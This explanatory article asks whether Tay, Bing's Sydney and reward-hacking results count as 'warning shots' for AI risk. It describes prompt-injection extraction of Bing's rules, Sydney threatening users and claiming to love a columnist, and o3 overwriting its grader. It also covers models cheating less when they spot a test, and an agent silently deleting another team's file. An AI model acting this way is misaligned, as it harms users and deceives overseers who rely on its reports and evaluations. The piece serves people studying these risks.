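# Past AI incidents as warning shots: Tay, Bing's Sydney and reward hacking

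## What would count as a warning shot, and whether Tay did

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a warning shot is an event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger or moves people to act on it. The danger is usually misalignment, in which an AI system acts against what its developers or users intended. Some researchers regard misalignment in very capable systems as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. No such disaster has happened, so people debating how seriously to take the risk rely on smaller events. The best known are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016; "Sydney", a persona that users met in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023; and many programs that earned high scores in ways their designers never wanted. In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the term "warning shot"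 for an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

People who disagree about these events often disagree about the facts. Just as often they mean different things by the term.

### How chatbots learn

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that starts by learning to predict text. Smerity's *TayAndYou* describes a crude early example from 1984, Mark V. Shaney, which chose each word according to how often it had followed the previous few. After "once upon a", it would very probably produce "time". Later models make these predictions with neural networks and learn from far more text, and they can reproduce whatever that text contains, including insults.

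Developers of current chatbots add a second stage, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rated highly. This stage borrows from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The reward is a proxy for the designer's goal, so a program can earn a high reward without achieving that goal. Tay appeared before chatbot developers adopted this stage.

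### Rival definitions

In 2020, AI safety researchers debated on web forums what should count as a warning shot. The strictest proposal required an event to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, who had doubted or dismissed existential risk from AI. The example was an AI system about as clever as a very clever politician that tries to take over the world but succeeds only in North Korea. The proposal came with a doubt that any such event would occur. The reasoning was that there is only a narrow range of ability between systems too weak to frighten anyone and systems too strong to fail, and a system in that range would probably recognise its position and wait.

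One critic replied that by this standard COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for pandemics, and that perhaps nothing would ever again count as one for any existential risk. The critic expected plenty of lesser failures, such as AI employees embezzling funds and AI assistants threatening their users.

A second definition requires harm. In December 2020, in the discussion that followed Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the AI safety researcher defined a warning shot for a given problem as a case in which a deployed model causes "obvious, real-world harm" because of that problem. Deception found in a laboratory test would not qualify, but a deceptive model that reached the public, misbehaved there and tried to evade detection would, even if it came nowhere near taking over. Hubinger expected no warning shot for deception, because a model that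 wanted to take over could wait until it was able to succeed.

Another participant in the debate instead judged events by whether they could bring experts to agree, so faults that developers catch during training could count as warning shots. By this standard, even a boat-racing program that exploited its reward was a minor warning shot, though others thought the incident was far too slight to count.

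The forecast depends heavily on the definition. A participant who also accepted laboratory cases gave rough guesses at the probability of several events, assuming that AI systems had become capable of the damage and nobody had yet solved the underlying problem. The participant gave 95% to an incident with slight damage and some loss of trust; 90% to conduct comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement by an AI system running a company; and 60% to a major attack that the system hid from its own users. A failed attempt to take over the world got 20%, which the participant described as little more than a refusal to rule it out. Two people with the same expectations but different definitions could therefore answer "very likely" and "unlikely" when asked whether a warning shot will come.

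The definitions reflect two roles a warning shot can play. It can provide evidence of a danger, or it can get people to take seriously a danger for which evidence already exists. One participant had the second role in mind and therefore thought that an event would count only if someone died or millions of dollars were lost. Those who cared about expert agreement put less weight on deaths. An event can also provide strong evidence without prompting much action. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths and showed the risk of pandemics about as clearly as any event could, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment or clean the air in buildings.

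In 2026 a group of writers who favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development turned to the job of waking people up. They set out eight conditions for a warning shot that leads to effective action:

- Likely: the event is plausible on present understanding.
- Timely: it comes before the chance of prevention has gone.
- Visceral: people notice it, and it makes an impression.
- Sudden: it happens quickly enough that people do not grow used to it by degrees.
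- Unexpected: it lies well outside what the audience had thought plausible, since otherwise they can write it off as a fluke.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- Backlash: it produces hostility to further AI development, and not enthusiasm for more AI as a defence.
- Response available: a worked-out policy is ready, with well-placed advocates.

An AI-assisted pandemic, one of the group's cases, would be visceral and sudden. But investigators might never trace it to AI, and the obvious reaction would be to put more AI into medicine. The group concluded that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. That conclusion depends partly on the backlash condition, which builds in the group's own view of what an adequate response is. An event after which governments merely demanded better testing would fail it. An event can also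 meet the attribution condition on the basis of a false story, which matters for Tay.

### What Tay was and what it posted

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The bot imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American woman and was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users. Tay's Twitter profile included the line "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets."

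Scherer's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) recounts that, within a day, Tay had called the Holocaust "made up", said that Black people should be in concentration camps and directed a sexual insult at the game developer Zoe Quinn. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (bot)* (2020). A week later, the company accidentally put the bot back online during testing. Tay got stuck tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, and Microsoft took it down again.

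Microsoft's explanation shifted over two days from Tay's learning to a security vulnerability. On 24 March, *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) quoted a company statement: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." The same day, a spokesperson blamed users for a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). On 25 March, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (Microsoft, 2016). Lee wrote that the team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability and the company had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He accepted full responsibility but did not identify the vulnerability.

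### How much Tay learned and how much it repeated

The famous account of Tay follows the first statement. In Scherer's version, which is typical, Tay began by repeating what trolls said to it and soon "learned" to say such things without anyone goading it.

The order of events suggests that users got Tay to post offensive messages through a simple command. Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, baited Tay for nearly six hours to little effect. Then one of them found that the words "repeat after me" made the bot echo whatever came next, and five minutes later another posted instructions on the board. Anyone could then make Tay post words they had chosen and share a screenshot. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether the company built the command in or Tay acquired it.

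The command does not explain everything Tay said. According to a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue of reported harms from AI systems, Tay produced both praise and abuse of Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, though no user had asked it to repeat either. Within 15 hours it had also called feminism a "cult" and said "i love feminism now". Scherer quotes another reply, in which Tay said the comedian Ricky Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

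But trolls did not necessarily teach Tay its unprompted remarks. Smerity looked at the replies that had attracted the most attention and judged that most were almost exact repeats of older text. One seemingly witty answer copied a tweet from a month earlier. On this account, Tay's training data was toxic before launch, and the bot may not have learned from its conversations at all. Smerity had to guess at Tay's design from outside, however, and the bot could have copied old tweets and also learned from users. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) takes a middle position. It objects to the words "AI", "learning" and "smarter" but describes a system that did incorporate text from its users. Storing and reusing phrases in this way would explain the contradictory remarks about feminism better than Tay having become bigoted would.

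The decisive evidence that Tay learned from trolls would be a phrase they fed it that it later used, unprompted, on somebody else. One blogger who had claimed this happened looked for examples, found none and withdrew the claim the same day. *media coverage of tayfail was all foam* (2016), a blog post, puts the total at about 500 articles on "tayfail" (a popular name for the affair), with no investigation or research in any from the major media. That is a little harsh on the reporter who checked the Jenner tweets, but the lack of investigation explains how the learning story spread so far on so little evidence. Tay most likely repeated many of its worst lines on command and drew much of the rest from old training text. It may also have learned some from trolls, though no one has shown this.

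### Tay as a sign of worse to come

Some commentators treated the episode as a forecast from the start. Madhumita Murgia of *The Telegraph* called Tay "artificial intelligence at its very worst - and it's only the beginning". Scherer asked what would happen when systems with more important jobs, such as teaching or controlling weapons, picked up bad behaviour from the people who used them.

In October 2016, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker compiled a timeline of reported AI failures, including Tay, in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*. They predicted that such failures would steadily become more frequent and more serious. Comparing AI safety with computer security, they argued that a failure of a narrow system, one built for a limited task, does moderate damage, as most successful hacks do. But a single failure of a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, might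 be catastrophic and leave no chance of recovery, they wrote. Safety would then require that no attack ever succeed, which they considered impossible.

The prediction that failures would become more frequent was almost certain to come true, because more systems in use and more journalists watching will lengthen any list of failures, even if each system becomes safer. The prediction that they would become more serious was less certain, but it has held up. In 2025 Anthropic, another AI company, disrupted a hacking operation in which an AI agent had carried out most of the work on its own. Hostile users had set the agent to its task, much as they had set Tay to repeating slurs, but they now had a much stronger tool.

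A list of recoverable failures cannot establish that a superintelligence's failure would be unrecoverable. That conclusion needs a separate argument about what such a system could do. Tay may even be evidence against it. According to Wikipedia, Yampolskiy himself commented that Tay had mimicked deliberately offensive people and that Microsoft had given it no understanding of inappropriate behaviour. More capable systems should have a better understanding of it.

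Several commenters in *What can we learn from Microsoft's Tay*, an online discussion of what the episode meant for AI risk, objected that Tay was a parrot with no goals and no idea what a Nazi was. One said that if you paint a Chinese flag on a wolverine and poke it, it will bite you, but biting is not the main danger from the Chinese army. Another answered that the comparison should be between developers, because the people who build, fund and promote today's narrow systems resemble those who will build far more capable ones.

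This answer makes better use of Tay as an example because it holds regardless of what was happening inside the bot. Microsoft could have learned from a 2015 case that Ingram notes, in which Gawker Media tricked a Coca-Cola bot into retweeting Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. It could also have taken simple precautions, such as a list of banned words and human moderators for the first few days. Microsoft did not prepare for the simplest form of abuse, even though it had foreseen controversy and given Tay canned answers on some sensitive subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014.

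### Tay's verdict

Tay was not a warning shot by the strictest definition, since nothing in the reaction suggests that it changed the minds of half the people who doubted existential risk. Scherer observed at the time that the press mostly blamed the trolls. Microsoft had released a successor, Zo, by December.

Under Hubinger's definition, a warning shot must be about a named problem, so whether Tay qualifies depends on the problem. Tay was a deployed system that insulted real people in public, so the harm was obvious, if small. It counts as a warning about careless release but not about deception, since nothing suggests that it had aims to conceal. It counts as a warning about misalignment only in a loose sense, because its posts were contrary to what Microsoft intended but gave the users who typed "repeat after me" exactly what they wanted.

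If a warning shot is an event that could bring experts to agree, Tay came closest to being one on how to handle chatbots. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later credited it with "a great influence on how Microsoft is approaching AI". Tay settled nothing about the dangers of advanced AI, and several commenters who debated the incident thought they had learned nothing new from it.

By the eight conditions of 2026, Tay was timely and sudden, and visceral enough to make headlines, but it produced no backlash against AI development. People attributed the incident to AI largely because they believed a machine had learned hatred from the internet in a day, which is the least supported part of the story. Such a belief can alarm people whether or not it is true, but it is poor evidence of a danger.

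A single public case like Tay can prove that a certain kind of failure is possible, in this instance at a large company that had filters and had run tests, but it cannot show how often such failures happen. XiaoIce, the Chinese chatbot on which Microsoft may have based Tay, had by then held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident, and chatbots that behave well rarely make the news. A single case also cannot reliably show what caused the failure while the company keeps the code and logs private.

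## Bing's Sydney and the complaint that the bar keeps moving

Seven years after Tay, Microsoft released Sydney, a far more capable chatbot, and within days it was threatening users without being told to repeat anything. Some users provoked it on purpose, but others did so with ordinary questions. The episode also added to a lasting complaint that whatever an AI system does, sceptics will reply that a real warning would have to be worse.

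### From a support forum to the front page

Sydney was Microsoft's code name for a chat feature in its Bing search engine. The company had been testing versions of it in India since late 2020, according to a statement in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained about Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) recounts that the bot became rude when Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta spoke of reporting it, it answered, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they closely resemble those other users got three months later.

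Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group. According to the timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024), someone had extracted its hidden instructions by 10 February through prompt injection, a message written to make a language model disregard its developer's instructions. After Marvin von Hagen tweeted the bot's rules, Bing found the tweet, called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you." When another user asked where *Avatar 2* was showing, Bing insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and added, "You have not been a good user."

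The most famous conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, who published the transcript on 16 February. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through it step by step in his newsletter *AI #1*. Roose asked what the bot's "shadow self" would be like, using Carl Jung's term for the side of their personality that people hide. Bing wrote a list of destructive acts, which vanished from the screen. Roose then asked what might hypothetically satisfy such a self, and got a new list that included hacking websites and spreading misinformation. Later he asked Bing for a secret it had never told anyone. Bing said that it loved him and kept insisting that he was unhappy in his marriage.

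The same day, the philosopher Seth Lazar reported that Bing had threatened to kill him for exposing its plans to Roose. His video shows the bot deleting a threat after making it. Bing also compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a 1990s murder.

In its review of the first week, Microsoft treated the problem as minor. The company wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, that the model sometimes copied the user's tone, and that most users would never see this. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called it disingenuous to reduce the failures to a matter of tone. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Gupta had described them on the company's own forum in November.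 Within two weeks of the launch, Microsoft had capped conversations at five messages and each user at 50 messages a day. Bing now declined to continue when users asked about its feelings.

### What caused the hostility

The explanation that most commentators adopted came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, in a comment that thezvi reprinted. Gwern guessed that Bing, unlike ChatGPT, had not gone through the second stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers. In this account, OpenAI had given Microsoft a more powerful model, probably an early GPT-4, but not the data and tools for human-feedback training. ChatGPT's success then set off a race with Google, and Microsoft had about two and a half months to ship a product, so its engineers would have taken a short cut and tuned the model on sample dialogues. Bing also fed web search results to the model, so an unfriendly article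 or a user's old tweet could become part of the conversation.

Much of this has held up. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing ran on GPT-4, and *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the model without more training. It is still unclear why the bot became hostile and not merely unreliable. Contributors to an online discussion that February suggested that Microsoft had chosen the personality badly, or that hidden instructions to resist manipulation had made the bot suspicious. Microsoft blamed long conversations, which fits Roose's case better than some others. One contributor found that the bot turned defensive over a harmless question about pictures made of text characters, after only about four conversations.

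In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had tried GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, Microsoft first denied that these tests had involved GPT-4 and then confirmed that they had. Gupta may therefore have been talking to an early GPT-4, though nobody has established that.

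### Whether Bing was misaligned

*Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (Hubinger, 2023) collected some of the most striking exchanges on 15 February, the day before Roose's column. Hubinger argued that Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want a chatbot that threatened customers, and had done a poor job of training it not to. ChatGPT also made things up, but users found it very hard to make it produce threats. Hubinger also raised the "scary hypothesis" that Bing might run on a larger model and that failures of this kind might be harder to remove from larger models. Gwern's guess, if correct, greatly weakens that hypothesis. If Microsoft skipped the training stage that normally makes a chatbot polite, Bing's behaviour cannot show that the stage stops working on larger models.

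In the comments on Hubinger's post, one critic objected that a language model can write "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without computing anything about the user or about killing. Hubinger answered that the charge depended only on what the model's developers had wanted, not on what went on inside the model. Another participant thought the threats probably had no real intent behind them, but that it was overconfident to rule it out because nobody had a principled way to tell a language model's inventions from its plans.

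One reader tried a crude test by telling Bing that seeing a certain actor's name would put the user's life in danger, and then provoking it. In about five such conversations, Bing often sounded annoyed and broke off, but it never printed the name. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the hostile language did not extend to an attempt to do harm. But a threat can matter even without intent behind it. Researchers were already building systems in which a language model writes a plan and other software turns it into a robot's movements, where a violent sentence could lead to a violent act.

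Karnofsky's *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* answers its title question with "yes and no". Karnofsky, who had written at length about AI catastrophe, thought Bing was probably acting out a kind of story it had seen before and had not developed goals of its own. The AI Incident Database's *Improv AI* reads the Roose transcript similarly, suggesting that a chatbot accepts whatever premise its partner supplies and builds on it, as improvising actors do. Karnofsky's "yes" was because companies were racing to build ever larger systems, and when a system misbehaved, outsiders could only speculate about why. Karnofsky expected Bing's behavior to improve soon and warned that this "might even provide false reassurance".

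The careers organisation 80,000 Hours was less worried. Its article *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* compares the launch to that of a famously buggy video game and concludes that Bing "isn't a misalignment failure". The disagreement with Hubinger is mostly about the word "misalignment". 80,000 Hours agreed that Bing did things its designers did not want, but reserved the word for systems that pursue goals, because such systems might seek power to achieve them. It did see evidence that companies in a race may release products before they are ready. That conclusion doesn't depend on a theory of how the model works internally, and it is the best supported of any drawn from the episode, especially after the later news about the Indian tests.

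### A forecast put to the test

In 2020, a critic predicted that AI assistants would threaten their users, and that such threats would make it clear to most people that there was a serious problem. The first prediction came true in under three years.

Whether the second half is true depends on what "a serious problem" means. If it means that chatbots can behave badly and that companies must work to stop them, the industry acted as though it agreed. In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, written a year later, Roose recalled constant news coverage and mentions in congressional hearings. Other companies had stripped their chatbots of anything resembling a strong personality. Engineers at one of them reportedly listed "don't break up Kevin Roose's marriage" as the top priority for a coming release.

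There is much less evidence that Sydney alerted people to the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Some observers were frightened for the first time, but thezvi also found many users annoyed that Microsoft had spoiled their fun, and one reader of Hubinger's list of threats joined the waiting list because Bing sounded entertaining. Coverage and hearings are evidence of attention, but they don't show what most people came to believe.

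Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a gloomier forecast that proved more accurate. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk dated 26 February 2023, he imagined a language model that threatens to kill the user's family when it faces a bad rating (Christiano, 2023). He would have loved people to respond with "no more language models" but predicted that they would carry on. Bing had threatened to kill Lazar ten days before the talk, and in 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a user to die. Companies corrected their products and kept building language models.

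### Gwern's argument that no event will count

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), Gwern uses the reaction to Sydney to argue that people who are waiting for a warning shot will never get one. Gwern starts from the claim that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing bad happens in a warning shot, since otherwise people would call it a disaster. They see a harmless malfunction and have to decide for themselves whether it warns of anything. Someone who promises to worry once a warning shot occurs therefore hasn't said what evidence would convince them.

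An early AI system that is too weak to do damage will fail clumsily, and clumsy malice is funny. Gwern compares such a system to a small child who coldly threatens to kill a parent. Adults laugh because they know nearly all children grow up to be decent. Parents who had reason to doubt this about their own child would not laugh, and nobody has as good a reason to expect that AI systems will turn out well.

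Then the developer patches the fault, which makes it look like an ordinary bug. Gwern thinks the patches to Sydney fixed nothing fundamental. Meanwhile, articles and screenshots about Sydney had entered the text that companies use to train new models, and by 2024 users could get a Sydney-like character from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had not been trained as a chatbot. By then Sydney was old news. People had set its outbursts to music, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was posting "FREE SYDNEY".

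In the last step, people treat the harmless outcome as evidence of safety. Gwern compares this to the Cold War, whose many nuclear near misses some people cite as proof that the danger was never great. The same people then say they will worry when there is a real warning shot, but they seldom specify what would count as one. Gwern links this habit to the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from safe practice because nothing bad has followed.

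The third step is stronger than Gwern makes it, because patching can do more than hide a problem. Christiano pointed out that when developers penalise a system for misbehaviour they have caught, it can learn to avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving only where nobody will catch it. Nothing suggests that Bing learned the second lesson, but good behaviour after a patch would look the same in either case.

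### Has anyone moved the bar?

The first step is weaker, because the promise is circular only if the person making it refuses to name an event in advance. Hubinger named one in a 2020 definition.

That definition requires harm, so it also conflicts with Gwern's premise that nothing bad happens in a warning shot. Many people use the term for a limited disaster that warns of a greater one, and no one would find an AI system that killed a dozen people adorable. The failures that seem funny and are easy to patch are harmless ones like Sydney's. Still, harm would not settle how people interpret an event. If hackers released an AI agent that did a trillion dollars of damage, many might conclude that the world needed better cybersecurity. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, by contrast, killed no one but turned much of the American public against nuclear power. Gwern is right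 that the facts of an event do not determine how people react, but this means that people can also take a harmless event as a warning.

The charge of moving goalposts holds only if the same person set the bar and later raised it. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says people argued in about 2010 that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, to "a collective shrug". But the passage names none of those people, and the ones who shrugged may never have said they would take notice. Gwern's sceptic is likewise a composite, with invented quotations.

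The bar can appear to move even if no sceptic changes their standard of evidence. Each incident persuades the sceptics whose standard it meets, leaving only those who required more all along. The typical standard among the remaining sceptics therefore rises.

To show that someone has moved the bar, a critic would need a named person, a standard that person stated beforehand and a later refusal to honour it. The case of Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, meets the first two conditions. Ng described his young children's hopeless attempt to fool him at hide-and-seek and was sure that if AI ever learned to deceive people deliberately, everyone would see it coming well in advance. He would be moving the bar if he dismissed a clear case of deliberate deception by asking for a worse one.

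Discounting an event can also be reasonable. An event is evidence of a danger only to the extent that it is more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. A hastily tuned model that imitates internet text would probably have insulted people whether or not advanced AI will one day seek power, so the insults are weak evidence that it will. Gwern did as much as anyone to supply this harmless explanation, and Karnofsky cited it as a reason for calm. But the explanation has to be checked before it can justify dismissing the event, and Microsoft never released what outsiders would need to check it.

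### The charge against the believers

Some critics thought the people raising the alarm were the ones with flexible standards. Mike Solana mocked the reaction in *It's a chat bot, Kevin*, published in his newsletter, Pirate Wires. He complained that the evidence consisted largely of screenshots from anonymous users and that a newcomer could not learn from Kevin Roose what these models were or what they could do. Many people claimed that the AI had named itself Sydney, but that was a leaked product code name.

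Solana had a point about Roose, because the bot was responding to his request for a dark side. thezvi, though far more worried about AI than Solana, agreed that the bot had answered the question well. Some of the alarm was also overblown. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, a post from the time, credited Bing with "human-level intelligence", which it did not have. People who worry about AI have a practical reason to avoid such claims, and some have warned their colleagues that false alarms could lead people to ignore later warnings.

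The charge does not rule out the von Hagen and *Avatar* exchanges as evidence, since nobody in them had asked the chatbot to play a villain. But it does show that believers who take a chatbot's threats as evidence of the danger must take the absence of threats as at least slight evidence against it. Anyone who counted Bing against the industry in February 2023 should therefore have given the industry some credit for ChatGPT, which had many more users and hardly ever threatened them. Karnofsky's remark about false reassurance is consistent with this rule. Once a company has trained a chatbot specifically not to threaten people, we would expect the chatbot to be polite whether or not a deeper fault remains, so its politeness is weak evidence either way.

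## Specification gaming, from a boat race to the Hugging Face intrusion

Outsiders could only guess why Tay and Sydney misbehaved, because Microsoft kept the code and logs private. Laboratory cases are better evidence about causes, since researchers know what they rewarded and can usually repeat the experiment. Many of these cases involve specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its literal objective without doing what its designer wanted. When a system does this to get a reward or score during training or testing, researchers call it reward hacking.

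### The boat race

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, explains that the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The team assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon, where it steered in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average.

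Nothing had malfunctioned. Circling scored higher than any boat could by finishing the course normally, and the training never measured whether the agent was racing.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) traces the result to reward shaping, which gives an agent rewards along the way because a reward only at the end is hard to learn from. Shaping is safe if the designer assigns each position *s* a number Φ(*s*), such as its distance along the course, and gives the agent a reward of Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for moving from *s* to *s*′. These rewards add up to zero around any closed loop, so an agent gains nothing by going in circles. The CoastRunners targets, by contrast, gave points again on every lap. The formula makes only the extra rewards safe, so it doesn't help if the designer has described the final goal wrongly.

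Clark and Amodei suggested having people demonstrate the task or give feedback on the agent's attempts. They also suggested training the agent on many similar games, so that it could pick up some "common sense" about what a race is for.

### A list of loopholes

In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, published a master list of such cases. Krakovna merged several existing lists, including one by Gwern, and invited further examples through an online form. A solution qualified if it met the stated objective but defeated the designer's purpose, and if it was clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. The list began with 30 examples and grew to about 60 in two years.

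In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. A third agent learned from human feedback, one of the remedies Clark and Amodei had suggested. It was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded.

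The list reached the general press, including the video-game site Kotaku, which quoted Krakovna's description of the boat race as a "classic example". Krakovna had spent about ten hours on the list and was surprised by its influence, which she attributed partly to the list being fun to read. She found it most useful in arguments, because people who hear of a single case tend to reply that the designer should just close the loophole, and that reply is less convincing after 50 cases.

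### The dispute over the boat race

One participant in the 2020 debate over warning shots counted the boat race as a minor warning shot. He thought it had taught people that a wrong reward can produce bad behaviour, though he could not see why such an obvious lesson had been so influential. His opponent, who counted only incidents that caused deaths or large losses, agreed that the race was evidence that AI systems would be misaligned by default, but thought it was not enough to alert most people to the danger.

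The first participant also gave the race little weight as evidence. In his experience, many experts who dismissed the danger expected advanced AI to come from a very different method, so they could learn nothing about it from a boat trained by reinforcement learning. Experts who expected current methods to succeed mostly accepted already that misalignment would be very bad. Alex Irpan, who worked on reinforcement learning, was at first annoyed by the fuss because specialists already knew that agents do strange things when the reward is wrong. He changed his mind when he needed an illustration himself and found nothing more compelling than the boat video.

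So the race gave specialists a useful way to explain something they already believed, but it didn't change their minds. It also didn't hurt anyone. *Incident 65*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the race, lists OpenAI as both the system's developer and the party it harmed.

A list of such cases can prove that specification gaming recurs across very different methods, from hand-written rewards to human feedback. Like the single case of Tay, however, it cannot show how often the problem occurs, because nobody recorded all the training runs in which agents did what their designers wanted. The list's growth also cannot show whether gaming increases with capability, since contributors chose striking cases and the list's popularity may have brought in more of them.

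A much bigger collection has the same weakness. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them (6%) as reward hacking, but the rate across all tasks is unknown because nobody knows how many tasks drew no complaint.

### Measured rates

To measure how often a model cheats, researchers have to run it many times on fixed tasks and check every run. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with OpenAI's o3. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, it cheated in about 30% of runs, and on one task it eventually cheated in every run. METR suspected that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could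 read the whole scoring program there, though those tasks may also have been harder. METR warned that its methods had probably missed many cases.

In one run, o3 replaced the program that graded its work with one that always gave a perfect score. Krakovna had once said that there were no real examples of an agent taking control of its own reward, probably because agents at the time could do so little, but by 2025 they were capable enough to do it.

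A more important difference from the early cases is that o3 could recognize its own plan to cheat. The CoastRunners agent knew nothing about races, so it could not have known that it was cheating. But when METR showed o3 one of its plans to cheat and asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on another task. When METR presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, although it may have realized that the scenario was fictional.

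A year later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, in which models must find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, based on 475 runs per model. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a lot.

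The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Rates varied widely even within one company, as another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

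These figures are much better evidence than a list, but a model's measured rate of cheating depends on the test. On Gray Swan's test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports about 10% for Fable and 30% for Opus on a different set of tests. Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of test. When Hoang told Astra that a chess match would measure "your ability", Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026). After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help, Astra used an engine in none of five games. Some of what researchers count as cheating may therefore be a reasonable reading of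 a vague rule.

A low cheating rate can also mean that a model has recognised the test. When peralice added a line to one task saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had barely changed the previous version's rate. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it rests mainly on one artificial task. If the result holds, developers will find it harder to learn from tests how their best models behave outside them.

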